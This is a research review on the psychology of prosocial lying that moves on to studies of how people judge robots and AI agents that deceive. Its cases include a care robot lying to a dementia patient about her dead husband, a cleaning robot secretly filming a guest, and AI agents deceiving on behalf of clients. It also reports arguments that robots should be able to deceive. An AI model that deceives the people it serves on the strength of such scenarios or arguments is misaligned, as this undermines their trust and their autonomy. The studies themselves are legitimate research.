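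But speakers and listeners do not always agree. In Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie*, a podcast interview, Levine describes research on how doctors and patients think a doctor should handle a poor but uncertain prognosis. Both groups thought full honesty was best, but doctors preferred silence to false hope and patients preferred the reverse. Levine suggests that silence spares the doctor the guilt of lying and perhaps some legal risk, but leaves the patient to imagine the worst. She gives no figures for the size of the disagreement.

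### Lies that rest on a guess

Levine's stories tell participants whether the listener can use the truth, but in real life the liar often has to guess. In a chapter of *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018), Lupoli, Levine and Adam Greenberg call a lie "paternalistic" if the liar means to benefit the listener but has to make assumptions about what is good for them. They contrast this with an "unequivocal" prosocial lie, which both people know to be in the listener's interest, and treat the two as ends of a scale. A friend who calls a poor poem wonderful tells a paternalistic lie, but the lie is less paternalistic if the poet has said beforehand that she only wants encouragement.

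In five of the chapter's seven experiments, participants played a version of the sender-receiver game in which they received a message about a coin flip, supposedly from another person. They then learned the real result and saw that a correct guess led to one prize and a wrong guess to another. In the paternalistic version, the two prizes were different but about equally popular in pilot tests, so a sender who lied had apparently decided which one the participant ought to have. In the unequivocal version, the lie gave the participant two lottery tickets instead of one.

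| Experiment | Prizes | Moral character of liar (1–7) | Moral character of truth-teller (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (192 people) | Safer or riskier gamble | 3.62 | 4.94 |
| Study 1 | One or two lottery tickets | 4.54 | 3.99 |
| Study 2 (189 people) | Chance of a McDonald's or Whole Foods gift card | 3.50 | 5.26 |
| Study 3 (534 people) | Chance of $10 today or $30 in three months | 3.67 | 5.40 |
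| Study 3 | One or two lottery tickets | 4.70 | 4.50 |

Participants rated paternalistic liars well over a point lower than truth-tellers in all three experiments. In the lottery-ticket versions, they rated liars higher than truth-tellers, but the difference was much smaller. It fell just short of significance in Study 1 (p = 0.06) and was not significant in Study 3.

Study 3 also measured three possible reasons for the resentment. Compared with participants who had heard the truth, those who had heard a paternalistic lie believed less strongly that the sender was trying to do what was best for them (by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale). They believed more strongly that the sender had violated their autonomy (by 1.00 point) and had misjudged which prize they wanted (by 1.33 points). Lupoli and his co-authors then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the lie's effect on moral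 character ratings passed through each belief. The paternalistic lie lowered these ratings by 1.73 points. Doubts about the sender's intentions accounted for between 0.62 and 1.06 points of this, the sense of violated autonomy for 0.10 to 0.28, and the misjudged preference for 0.05 to 0.21. So people seem to resent these lies mainly because they doubt that the liar meant well. But the researchers measured each belief with a single question, and participants who already disliked the sender may have answered all three more harshly.

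When the lie was unequivocal, participants believed more strongly in the sender's good intentions than when the sender told the truth, and they did not feel that the lie violated their autonomy.

Participants thought liars had misjudged their preferences, whichever prize came with the lie. This is strange because the experimenters had switched the prizes for half of them. In Study 4, the researchers asked 223 people in advance whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Participants were less satisfied with a prize that came through a lie (4.65) than with one that came through the truth (5.49), and the drop was about the same whether or not they got the prize they had wanted. People who got their preferred prize through a lie were slightly happier (5.30) than people who got the other prize honestly (4.75), but the difference was just short of significance.

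Explaining the lie helped only a little. In Study 5, some senders added the message "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." This raised ratings of liars' moral character from 4.31 to 4.74. Participants could also take away part of the sender's possible $10 bonus. They took about $2 from liars and $1.23 from truth-tellers, and the message didn't detectably change how much they took.

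These games may exaggerate how much people resent everyday kind lies. The participants could not tell why a stranger would want them to have $30 in three months rather than $10 today, so the lie may have looked pointless, whereas the motive behind false praise of a poem is easier to guess. People had also disliked the pointless lies in Levine and Schweitzer's games. In a pilot study with real senders, 44 of 148 lied, and on average they agreed that they had chosen the message in the receiver's interest. They may well have meant it, but the receivers had no way to know that.

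Study 6 used stories with more obvious motives. In one, the participant is trying to lose weight and asks a friend, Jill, what she recommends at her favorite restaurant. Jill says her favorite is the salad, but it is really the double cheeseburger. Across three such stories, participants rated the liar 4.54 if the two people had discussed what the participant wanted and 3.99 if they had not. So knowing the listener's wishes makes a lie more acceptable in ordinary life too. But no version had an honest Jill, so the study can't show whether either lie made her look worse than the truth would have.

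Even a guarantee of good intentions improved judgments of the liar only slightly. In Study 7, a narrator told half of the participants that the liar, for instance an official who had denied a security threat, sincerely wanted what was best for them. This raised ratings of the liar's moral character from 3.53 to 3.76, still below the midpoint of the scale. These participants averaged only 4.68 out of 7 when asked whether the liar was trying to do what was best for them, although the story had just said so. The official, the doctor and the financial adviser in these stories all withheld information that people could have used, which would also count against them under Levine's rule.

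In the Hidden Brain interview, Levine recommends asking people what they want to hear, but adds that she has not studied such conversations directly. She also remembers an adviser who used to ask, "so do you want the truth?", which left her little choice but to say yes.

### People overestimate the harm of honesty

A liar who has to guess is also likely to guess wrong in a particular direction. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) randomly assigned people to be honest, to be kind, or just to be conscious of how they communicated in every conversation for three days. Other participants only imagined doing this, so the researchers could compare what people expected honesty to be like with what it was like. In a laboratory experiment, people had to answer personal and potentially difficult questions honestly while talking with someone close to them. In another, they gave someone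 close to them honest negative feedback.

In all of the experiments, people underestimated how pleasant honesty would be and how close it would bring them to others, according to UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think*. The researchers concluded that avoiding honesty "may be a mistake".

The participants could choose their own words, and in the later experiments they were talking to people who knew them well. The experiments therefore show that honesty as people practice it goes better than they fear, but not that a blunt truth is harmless. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) similarly argues that honest messages can bring people closer and help the recipient grow, especially when the speaker delivers them in a way that makes the recipient receptive. *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*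 (Le, 2025) found that people in couples benefited both from being honest and from seeing their partner as honest.

People make a similar mistake in arguments. Dorison and Minson (*You can't handle the truth!*) ran four studies with 1,707 participants and found that people in a disagreement overestimated how threatened the other side felt.

Levine's rule permits a lie when the truth is very painful and not very useful. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate the pain and underestimate the usefulness, and both errors make a lie seem more justified than it is. Someone who sincerely tries to lie only when the truth would do unnecessary harm will therefore probably lie too often.

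### Who people approve of and who they choose

The studies so far mainly measured what people think of a lie or a liar. In *Selective (dis)honesty*, Cantarero and Białek (2025) also asked whose feedback people would choose. In their story, Kate and Amy have each cooked a bad dish. Kate handles criticism well and Amy handles it badly. Four acquaintances comment privately on both dishes. One praises both, one tells both cooks the truth, one praises only Amy's dish, and one praises only Kate's. In the first study, 296 Americans rated all four from 1 to 7.

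| Feedback-giver | Moral character | "Good" alone | Trustworthy | Harm done by the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised both cooks | 5.21 | 4.91 | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Praised only the fragile cook | 5.06 | 4.83 | 4.19 | 3.16 |
| Told both the truth | 4.77 | 5.00 | 5.53 | 3.62 |
| Praised only the resilient cook | 3.73 | 3.65 | 3.38 | 4.47 |

Participants rated the person who praised only the fragile cook and the person who lied to both cooks as almost equally moral, and both as significantly more moral than the honest person. Cantarero and Białek had predicted that the one who praised only the fragile cook would seem the most moral. Participants did not mind inconsistency if it suited the listener, but they objected to the person who lied to the cook who could take criticism and criticized the one who could not.

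The liar's higher score for moral character depends heavily on how moral character is defined. The score is the average of four scales: bad to good, immoral to moral, merciless to empathetic, and violent to peaceful. The last two are largely about gentleness, so they favor anyone who praises a bad dish. On the bad-to-good scale alone, the liar, the honest person and the one who praised only Amy did not differ significantly. Similarly, in the money games, moral character ratings rose and fell mostly with perceived warmth.

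Participants rated the honest person almost two points higher than the liar on trustworthiness, a much larger gap and in the opposite direction. They also did not think honest comments had done more harm overall than constant praise.

In the second study, 584 other Americans read the same story and rated the four people. Each participant then chose one of the four to judge a dish cooked by the participant, by another person, or by someone who takes criticism very personally.

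| Feedback-giver chosen | For oneself | For another person | For a fragile person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told both the truth | 59% | 64% | 52% |
| Praised both cooks | 17% | 12% | 22% |
| Praised only the fragile cook | 15% | 9% | 19% |
| Praised only the resilient cook | 10% | 14% | 6% |

The honest person was the most popular choice in every group, though participants again rated the liar as the most moral. In a supplementary study where people chose only for themselves, 70% of the 213 participants picked the honest person.

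Two of the four would praise a fragile person, and 41% of participants chose one of these two for a fragile person, compared with 22% when choosing for an unspecified person. But more than half still chose someone who would be honest with the fragile person. Cantarero and Białek predicted roughly that people would want the truth for themselves and comfort for the fragile. The figures point that way, but participants were not significantly more likely to choose either of the two kind liars for a fragile person than for themselves.

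Some of the smaller percentages may be noise. It is hard to defend choosing the person who praised only the resilient cook, whichever cook the choice is for, yet 14% of participants chose this person for an unspecified cook, slightly more than chose the person who always praised. Some of these participants probably answered carelessly or mixed up the names.

People can approve of a kind liar without choosing her as a judge, partly because approval and choice concern different qualities. Someone rating a liar's character can give credit for kindness, but someone choosing a judge for a dish wants to find out whether it is good, and a person who praises every dish cannot help with that. A cook who has read that Mary praises everything also has little reason to feel proud when Mary praises her dish. Similarly, in the money games, people were more willing to lend money to a kind liar but less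 willing to believe one.

Another difference is that the ratings concern what a person has already done, while the choice concerns what that person will do next. Someone can be glad that a friend lied about an outfit at the bar and still not want a friend who routinely lies about outfits. This would explain why Levine's participants wanted certain lies while most of Cantarero and Białek's wanted an honest judge. Levine's rule would also favor honesty in the cook's case, because a cook who has just made the dish can still learn from criticism.

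People do not always give others the honesty they would choose for themselves. In their earlier study of failed dishes, Cantarero and colleagues told participants that a stranger would read their comment, and 46% chose to say that the dish looked nice. Participants lied more often when the cook handled failure badly (55%) than when the cook handled it well (38%). They lied most often (59%) when the cook handled failure badly but cared about cooking and wanted to improve. When the cook handled failure badly and had no wish to improve, 50% lied. The researchers had expected the most lies in this last case, because the truth would be of little use to the cook. Their finding is hard to reconcile with Levine's rule, since a cook who wants to improve has the most use for criticism. They suggest that participants may have been afraid of discouraging someone who was trying hard.

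### Saying that lying is wrong

People also judge what others say about lying. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compared people who tell the same lie after saying either that lying is never acceptable or that it sometimes is. Only the first kind of liar is a hypocrite, so one might expect people to prefer the second.

Across six studies with 3,545 participants, people penalized speakers who said lying is sometimes acceptable more than hypocrites who said it never is but lied anyway, according to the abstract of *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*. Participants were more willing to trust the speaker who took the absolute stance and, when the speaker was a politician, to vote for them. Levine, who worked on the studies, says in the Hidden Brain interview that this was true even of participants who thought lying is sometimes ethical. Ordinary people and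 elected officials both seem to expect this reaction, because they take a stricter stance on lying in public than in private.

Levine's explanation is that people worry someone who admits lying is sometimes right may go on to lie in the wrong situations. They expect fewer lies from someone who condemns all lying, even though that person will sometimes lie too.

Jensen and colleagues tested a closely related idea by comparing people who tell the truth without asking what effect it will have ("unconditional honesty") with people who first find out whether it will help or hurt ("looking"). Looking seems the better policy for anyone who accepts Levine's rule, since they can't apply the rule without knowing the consequences. Under standard decision theory, too, people should not turn down free, relevant information.

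In the suit story, 44% of participants who judged both versions gave different answers depending on whether the employee could change clothes. But in another group, who did not know whether the employee had a second suit, only 29% thought the colleague should find out before answering, while 58% thought he should simply tell the truth.

The next two experiments used a game in which a communicator flips a coin and reports the result. One report earns a partner $1 and the other costs the partner $1, and the truth is equally likely to do either. The communicator does not know which report helps the partner, but can find out for free before reporting. Participants rated communicators who told the truth without looking as more moral than those who looked, by 4.37 to 4.06 in one experiment and 5.48 to 4.68 in the other. In the first of these, participants also estimated how much money was in a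 jar, and gave more weight to advice from the communicator who had not looked.

The main reason seems to be fear of harmful lies. Participants thought that communicators who looked were more likely to tell harmful lies in general, which partly explained why they rated these communicators as less moral. They also rated communicators slightly lower for seeming likely to tell helpful lies. In the last experiment, the preference for unconditional honesty was weaker when communicators could commit in advance not to tell harmful lies.

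The researchers checked these suspicions against the behavior of 189 real communicators, of whom 81.5% chose to look.

| What a communicator who looked learned | Lied | Observers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The truth would cost the partner $1 | 45% (34 of 76) | 48% |
| The truth would earn the partner $1 | 1% (1 of 78) | 25% |

Observers were nearly right about how common helpful lies were but greatly overestimated how common harmful ones were. But communicators in the study had nothing to gain by hurting their partner. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks about the consequences of the truth may also discover that a lie would be convenient, so observers may have more reason to be suspicious.

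Another experiment replaced the coin with a question about how to give feedback to a coworker. Participants rated the unconditionally honest person 6.00 for morality and the one who would look for information first 4.89. They also preferred the honest person as a friend, coworker, manager and leader, much as people chose an honest judge for their cooking. People approve of a kind lie when a story gives them all the facts, but they are wary of letting someone else decide when to tell one.

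Levine has reached a similar view. She used to change a line in her son's picture book to say that honesty would "usually" not lead him down the wrong road. In the interview, she says she now teaches her children that honesty is the best policy, because telling an unnecessary truth is a smaller mistake than telling the wrong lie.

### How far stories can be trusted

Stories are good at showing which facts change people's minds. The layoff story shows that a wedding matters, because the wedding was the only detail that changed. Stories are less reliable for estimating how often people would approve of lies in real life. For example, it is easy to ask for an honest judge of a dish one has not cooked. Cantarero and Białek point out that they used a single story and asked for hypothetical choices, and that people's behavior usually changes much less than their intentions do.

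Stories also remove uncertainty, as money games do. The experiments on paternalistic lies suggest that approval drops when the liar does not know what the listener wants, so approval rates from stories that give all the facts are probably higher than they would be for ordinary kind lies. On the other hand, listeners never discover many ordinary lies, so they don't resent them.

Most of the stories also give the speaker only two possible remarks, neither of which is a tactful truth. The fixed messages in the games had the same limitation. Levine says in the interview that people miss chances to be both honest and kind when they treat lying and brutal honesty as the only options.

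### Culture and age

Many of these studies recruited only Americans, and attitudes may differ in other countries. Cantarero and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which people found kind lies more acceptable than selfish ones. They also cite early findings that people in individualistic cultures may favor a blunt truth over a kind lie more strongly than others do. If so, the preference for honest feedback found in the American studies could be weaker elsewhere.

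Jensen and colleagues cite research in which many children told kind lies by the age of three. Cantarero and colleagues cite work which found that by the ages of nine to eleven, children, like adults, see a helpful lie as less of a lie than a selfish one.

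## Scenario studies of robots that lie

Researchers have also used stories to find out what people think of robots that lie. They usually use the broader term "deception", because a robot can also mislead people with a groan or a concealed camera.

### What a robot can mislead people about

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher sorts robot deception by what the robot deceives people about. "External state deception" is about the world outside the robot. One of his examples is a medical robot that misleads patients about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. In "superficial state deception", a robot signals a capacity or feeling that it lacks. In "hidden state deception", a robot conceals a capacity or feeling that it has, as when it turns its eyes away from someone but keeps recording with a hidden camera.

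False praise of a poem is external state deception, and so are most of the kind lies in the studies of human liars. Danaher thinks such lies raise no special ethical problem when a robot tells them. If it would be right for a human to mislead someone about a fact, he sees no clear reason to hold a robot to a different standard. His claim is about which standards ought to apply, and he suspects it is true even if the public expects something different of robots.

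He argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception. People can judge each other's feelings only by behavior, so he thinks a robot that consistently behaves affectionately, in all the usual ways, gives equally good evidence of affection. Its signals mislead only if they conflict with its other behavior. He considers hidden state deception the most worrying kind and calls it a form of betrayal. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of research on human-robot interaction, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi report that the robotics scholar Sætra disagrees with this division. Sætra argues that people infer a robot's hidden states from its visible ones, so the two kinds are connected and both can be betrayals.

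### When another norm outweighs honesty

The robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argued in a 2017 book chapter that people should want robots to be able to deceive. As Danaher explains their view, every conversation has "standing norms", shared expectations about its purpose and rules. The usual purpose is to exchange true information. A speaker deceives by breaking these norms to serve some other goal, and the deception is acceptable if that goal outweighs the norms.

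Isaac and Bridewell also suggest telling a friend who has written a poem "you must have put a lot of work into it", which they consider evasive but not deceptive, since friends expect some politeness from each other. Calling a poor poem wonderful would still break the norms, though sparing the friend's feelings might justify it. They are lenient toward evasions, because the polite reply may well leave the poet with a false belief.

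The theory does not specify which goals are important enough. Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked the public about this in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. They call a norm that outweighs honesty a "superseding norm", and reasoned that people who think a robot has followed one should be able to name it when asked to justify the robot's behavior.

### Three stories about robots

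Rosero and colleagues recruited 498 people online, with an average age of 37, and gave each of them one of three stories.

In the external state story, a household robot helps care for Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband, Steven, will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago but tells her that he will be home soon. In the superficial state story, a robot in a home goods store is helping a worker, Anita, carry a couch. It says things like "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow", although it has no feelings, and Anita asks another worker to take its place. In the hidden state story, a cleaning robot in a vacation rental secretly films a guest.

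| | Comforting lie | Feigned pain | Secret filming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 166 | 161 |
| Mean approval (−100 to +100) | 22.7 | −39.3 | −74.6 |
| Standard deviation of approval | 59.4 | 56.8 | 47.2 |
| Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 60.4 | 78.3 |
| Answered "yes" when asked if it was deceptive | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 27.1% | 23.6% |
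| Said it could not be justified | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| Said nobody else was deceptive | 78.6% | 75.3% | 19.9% |

The comforting lie was the only deception that participants approved of on average. They thought it about as deceptive as the feigned pain, but their approval of it was 62 points higher, so their judgments did not depend only on how deceptive they thought the robot was.

Only 55% of participants said the comforting lie was deceptive, although the robot told Maria something it knew to be false. The rest were split evenly between "no" and "not sure". Some people may use "deceptive" only for conduct they disapprove of, and others may think a machine cannot deceive. In answer to a later question, 14 of the 169 said the robot was only following its programming or was unable to deceive. Rosero and colleagues had expected more uncertainty about the feigned pain, because scholars disagree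 about whether it is deception, but participants were about equally unsure in all three stories.

Ratings of the comforting lie averaged 22.7 but varied widely. Their standard deviation was slightly above the roughly 58 points expected if ratings were spread evenly from −100 to +100. Sampling error on the average is only about nine points either way, so the average was clearly above neutral. Still, a substantial minority probably disapproved. A bell curve with this average and spread would put about 35% of people below zero, although this is only a rough guide because the ratings did not follow a bell curve. Some disagreement is to be expected whoever tells the lie, since Jensen and colleagues' observers also disagreed about human speakers in the cases most favorable to lying.

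### Justifications and other deceivers

Participants answered "How would you justify what the robot did?" in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. For the comforting lie, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing Maria's feelings. Nearly everyone who justified the feigned pain said the robot was trying to bond with its coworkers. For the secret filming, 23 people suggested security and 15 suggested checking the quality of the cleaning. The security answers came partly from the story, in which the guest has read about a series of robberies in the area.

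These percentages only indirectly measure how many people found each deception justified, because the question prompts people to think of an excuse even if they do not believe it, and the figures include only answers that matched a common theme. The publisher's news article, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, reports that most participants said the secret filming could not be justified and that about half said the same of the feigned pain, but the actual figures were 58 of 161 (36%) and 38 of 166 (23%).

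Participants also said whether anyone other than the robot had been deceptive. In the filming story, 111 of the 161 named the owner or manager of the property, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. This does not fit the researchers' conclusion that people trace hidden deception to the designers. It fits better with Danaher's recommendation to ask whose motives a deceptive robot's signals serve, since a secret recording is useful to the homeowner.

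In each of the other two stories, about three-quarters of participants named nobody else. In Maria's case, 36 people named a programmer or developer, and four named her family or whoever had given her the robot. A participant who called a developer deceptive may not have blamed the developer, and could have thought the developer was right to plan the lie.

### Problems with the comparison

Rosero and colleagues used only one story for each type of deception, so the types differ in much more than what the deception is about. Maria is ill, the guest is a paying customer and Anita is at work. The feigned pain leaves another worker to carry a couch, and the filming invades someone's privacy. Most importantly for research on kind lies, only the lie to Maria is meant to help the person deceived. Participants may have approved of it because it was kind rather than because it was about the outside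 world.

Other examples suggest that motive may matter more than type. Danaher's medical robot also deceives people about the outside world, and it is hard to imagine participants approving of it. They might think better of a care robot that conceals a fall detector to save a patient embarrassment, or one that tells a lonely patient it enjoys her company. A study would need helpful and selfish versions of all three types to separate the effect of motive from that of type. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest writing general stories that could each be adapted to any type.

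The scenario in which the robot feigns pain is also a poor test of Danaher's view that superficial signals are usually not deceptive. Danaher's argument is about what people should conclude when they know only how a robot behaves, but participants also read that the robot could not have feelings.

The story about Maria makes lying look especially reasonable. Participants read that the truth might bring back painful memories and that her illness prevents her from remembering that Steven has died. They also read that the robot had to answer, because she would probably ask again if it ignored her, and that it could not consult her doctor every time. The story ends before Maria notices that Steven has not come home. The case is nearly ideal for Levine's rule, since the truth would hurt Maria and she could not use it. Approval would probably be lower for a robot that lied to someone who could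 remember the truth and act on it.

Some of the approval in Maria's story may have been for a robot that seemed to be looking after a sick woman, rather than for the lie, even though the researchers checked which behavior people had been thinking of. When asked, 110 of the 169 participants given the story explicitly named the lie. The researchers compared unclear answers with the participants' other responses.

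The study also did not include a version in which a human caregiver told Maria the same thing, so it cannot show whether people are more lenient toward robots than toward humans. Participants gave only a single approval score, so it is unclear whether the lie made the robot seem warmer or whether they would believe what it said next.

### How carers and patients see the same lie

Human carers often face questions like Maria's about a relative who has died. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* gives such a question as an example of when the truth can cause major distress. *Care That Matters*, a study of dementia care, includes an almost identical conversation. A resident who had dressed up to leave the nursing home asked where her husband was and was told that he was with their son at the cottage, although he had died several years earlier. Care staff in the study said they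 felt forced to lie when relatives had already hidden the truth.

Professionals call this a "therapeutic lie", and it is common. In a British study by James and colleagues (2006), 96% of care staff reported lying to residents with dementia. *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013) reports a much smaller survey in which 20 professionals (69%) had lied to someone who lacked mental capacity because they judged it was in that person's interests. Most of the Brazilian speech and language therapists surveyed for *Therapeutic lying* had also done it and considered it relatively ethical.

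These surveys are not directly comparable with the robot study, because the respondents were describing their own work and had reason to defend it. Carers also benefit from some of the lies. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) lists making medication easier to give and spending less time on explanations among the uses of therapeutic lies. A robot does not get tired of explaining, so there is less excuse for having one tell a convenient lie, although a care home that wanted quiet residents could still program it to do so.

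Patients' views are better evidence of whether the people who hear such lies find them acceptable. Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. All rejected lying with the intention to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in some circumstances. These answers conflict if taken literally, because a good lie is also meant to deceive. Like the people who would not call the robot's answer deceptive, they seem to have used "deceive" only for lies they disapproved of. They also thought the person telling a good lie had to know the patient well. A robot that gave every resident the same comforting answer would not meet that condition.

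*Therapeutic lying and approaches to dementia care in Ireland*, an all-Ireland study published by the Institute of Public Health, found that existing professional codes forbid lying to patients in any circumstances, although health professionals, unpaid carers and people with dementia all sometimes accept it. The Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* recommends a direct lie only when anything else would cause the person significant physical or psychological harm. It compares such lies to antipsychotic drugs, which doctors should use only in very limited circumstances.

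Carers can often avoid both the lie and the painful truth. *The use of the truth and deception in dementia care* reports that hospital staff were reluctant to tell either and preferred to distract the patient or leave the answer to a colleague. The robot could similarly have asked Maria to talk about Steven. Participants in the robot study did not see such an answer, so their approval of the lie does not show that they preferred it to a tactful change of subject.

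### Imagining oneself as the patient

Rosero and colleagues did not ask participants whether they would want a robot to lie to them if they had dementia. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports answers to a related question from a 2020 survey of 825 American adults, whose average age was 64. Respondents imagined that they had dementia and that their main carer let them believe an artificial companion was a real human.

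| Feeling about being allowed to believe this | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 8.8% |

The situation is realistic, because people with dementia may struggle to tell genuine interactions from artificial ones (Wang et al., 2025, *Social robots for people with dementia*). Women and older respondents were less comfortable with it. Respondents who were highly confident with computers had about twice the odds of being more comfortable, compared with less confident respondents.

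The two studies concern different deceptions, so they don't establish that people approve of a robot's kind lie to someone else but reject it for themselves. The robot misled Maria about her husband, while Berridge and colleagues asked about a lasting false belief about what the companion is, which is closer to superficial state deception. Their respondents might have disliked the idea of spending their last years attached to a machine but still welcomed an occasional comforting answer. Most of them (68.7%) also doubted that a talking companion would make them feel less lonely, so they may have seen little benefit to weigh against the deception. A direct test would give the same people two versions of Maria's story, one about a stranger and one about themselves.

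### Beyond dementia care

A few researchers have written scenarios about healthier listeners. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues, surveyed people about both human and robot deceivers and found that their acceptance of deception meant to help a learner depended on the risk involved and the learner's age. *What Should a Robot Do?*, by Rogers, Webber and colleagues, gave people and language models high-risk and low-risk dilemmas about robot deception. People and models largely agreed in the high-risk cases, where both put safety first.

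In their 2025 paper on social robots, Esposito and colleagues propose making kind lies more transparent by giving a robot small, seemingly involuntary signs of lying, like those that can reveal a human's lie. They suggest trying this first in a problem-solving game with students. It is hard to see how the idea would work for a lie like the one to Maria. The signs would make the lie more transparent only if she noticed them, and then it would no longer comfort her. A student who notices that the robot is lying to encourage them in a game loses much less.

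## Experiments comparing the same act by a human and by a machine

Maria's story had no human version for comparison. To test whether people hold machines to a different standard, researchers need two versions of a story that differ only in whether a human or a machine acts. If people judge the act differently in the two versions, there is a human-machine asymmetry.

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared the same prosocial lie told by a human and by an AI and measured warmth and integrity separately. The closest experiments on deception used lies and tricks that served someone other than the listener, and they found little difference between how people judged humans and machines. Experiments on medical decisions found a clearer difference.

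### A receptionist's lie

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, asked Americans about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Half the participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and half that Ken was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. Kneer also varied whether the statement was false or, because the manager had just gone out without Ken's knowledge, accidentally true. He recruited 399 people and analyzed the answers of 333.

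| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, accidentally true | Robot, accidentally true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Said Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

(The percentages for intention are calculated from Kneer's regression results.)

When the statement was false, participants were as ready to say that the robot was a liar and meant to deceive as they were to say so of the human. They also blamed the two about equally on a scale from 1 to 7 (p = 0.60). A rough calculation from the test result rules out a gap in blame of more than about 0.3 standard deviations.

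Participants' judgments of the human and the robot clearly differed only when the statement was accidentally true. Nearly everyone still thought the human had meant to deceive the guest, but about a fifth did not think so of the robot. Kneer treats this as a minor exception, but the gap of 19 percentage points is not small. Participants also blamed Ken less when his statement was accidentally true, whether he was human or robot. In the money games, similar accidents made no detectable difference to how people rated liars.

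These results seem to conflict with the earlier research in which people thought a robot's false statements in a game were unintentional. The likely reason is that Kneer's story states what Ken thinks, which someone talking to a real chatbot would not be told. The experiment shows that people will call a machine's statement a lie once they know that the machine had the correct information, but not that they would suspect a lie on their own.

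Ken's lie also protected the manager's quiet afternoon and did nothing for the guest. Kneer deliberately chose a lie without a kind purpose because he thought research had paid too much attention to beneficial deception by robots. A lie's purpose may affect whether people call it deception at all, since many participants in the study about Maria did not call the robot's comforting lie deceptive. That study offered "not sure" as an answer and Kneer's did not, which explains part of the difference between the results, but the comforting lie's kind purpose may also explain some of it.

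### Deceiving for an employer or a client

*Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) used a wider range of stories. Each participant read about five deceivers at work: a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a spokesperson for a drug company and a spokesperson for a government. The deceivers were all human for some participants and all AI for others. The researchers also varied whether participants benefited from the deception in the stories, were its targets, or read about deception between strangers.

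Participants answered on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was when the deceiver was an AI than when it was a human, adjusted for the participant's role in the story and for age, religiosity and other personal characteristics.

| Question | Difference for AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Is the deceiver's behavior permissible? | 0.02 | −0.33 to 0.37 |
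| Is it permissible to use the deceiver's services? | 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.45 |
| Would you trust the deceiver in general? | −0.01 | −0.42 to 0.40 |
| Would you want the deceiver's services? | 0.03 | −0.38 to 0.44 |
| How responsible is the deceiver? | −0.30 | −0.65 to 0.05 |
| How responsible is the beneficiary? | −0.53 | −0.91 to −0.16 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the intervals rule out any difference in permissibility or trust larger than about half a point on an 11-point scale.

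There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Sarkadi and colleagues recruited 810 people, but only 424 passed the attention checks and finished the survey. They were right to remove careless participants, but when almost half of a sample is lost, some of those who remain were probably careless too and passed the checks by luck. This is a particular problem for a null result, because people who haven't noticed whether the deceiver is a human or an AI will rate both the same.

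Two other results add to this doubt. Participants found the deception about as permissible when they were its targets as when they benefited from it, and it would be surprising if people really cared so little about being deceived. More religious participants also gave higher ratings throughout, finding the deception more permissible and trusting the deceiver more, but also holding the deceiver, the beneficiary and the AI's developers more responsible. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that religious belief shapes attitudes to deceptive AI. A simpler explanation is that some people set every slider high, including the one for how religious they are.

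The paper reports a 99% chance of detecting "a small effect size of 0.1" and concludes that any real difference must be tiny or absent. If that effect size means a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between human and AI, a sample of 424 would detect it only about 18% of the time. The confidence intervals are a better guide to how large the difference could be, though they depend on the quality of the participants' answers. Kneer lost a much smaller share of his sample (17%) and also found no difference in blame, which makes the null result somewhat more believable.

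All of this deception served an employer, a client or a government rather than the person deceived, so it was not prosocial in that sense. Some of it was not lying either, since the marketing machine never says anything false but exploits customers' mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third. The study therefore suggests that people judge humans and machines similarly when they mislead others as part of a job. It did not test whether people see an AI as kind when it deceives someone for their own good.

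### Forced medication and life support

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient in 2035 who refuses medication. A doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, although the nurse's own information suggests that it is not strictly necessary. The nurse, who is either a woman or a robot, then forces the medication on the patient or respects the refusal. In all four experiments, participants approved less of forced medication when the robot did it than when the human did. When the nurse respected the refusal, they generally judged the human and the robot about equally.

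Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, found a similar pattern in eight experiments with 5,837 people in total. In the basic story, Andy has been in a coma for five years, and a human or robot doctor concludes that he will probably never regain consciousness. Participants approved more of turning off his life support when the doctor was human. When the doctor kept it on, approval did not detectably differ between the human and the robot.

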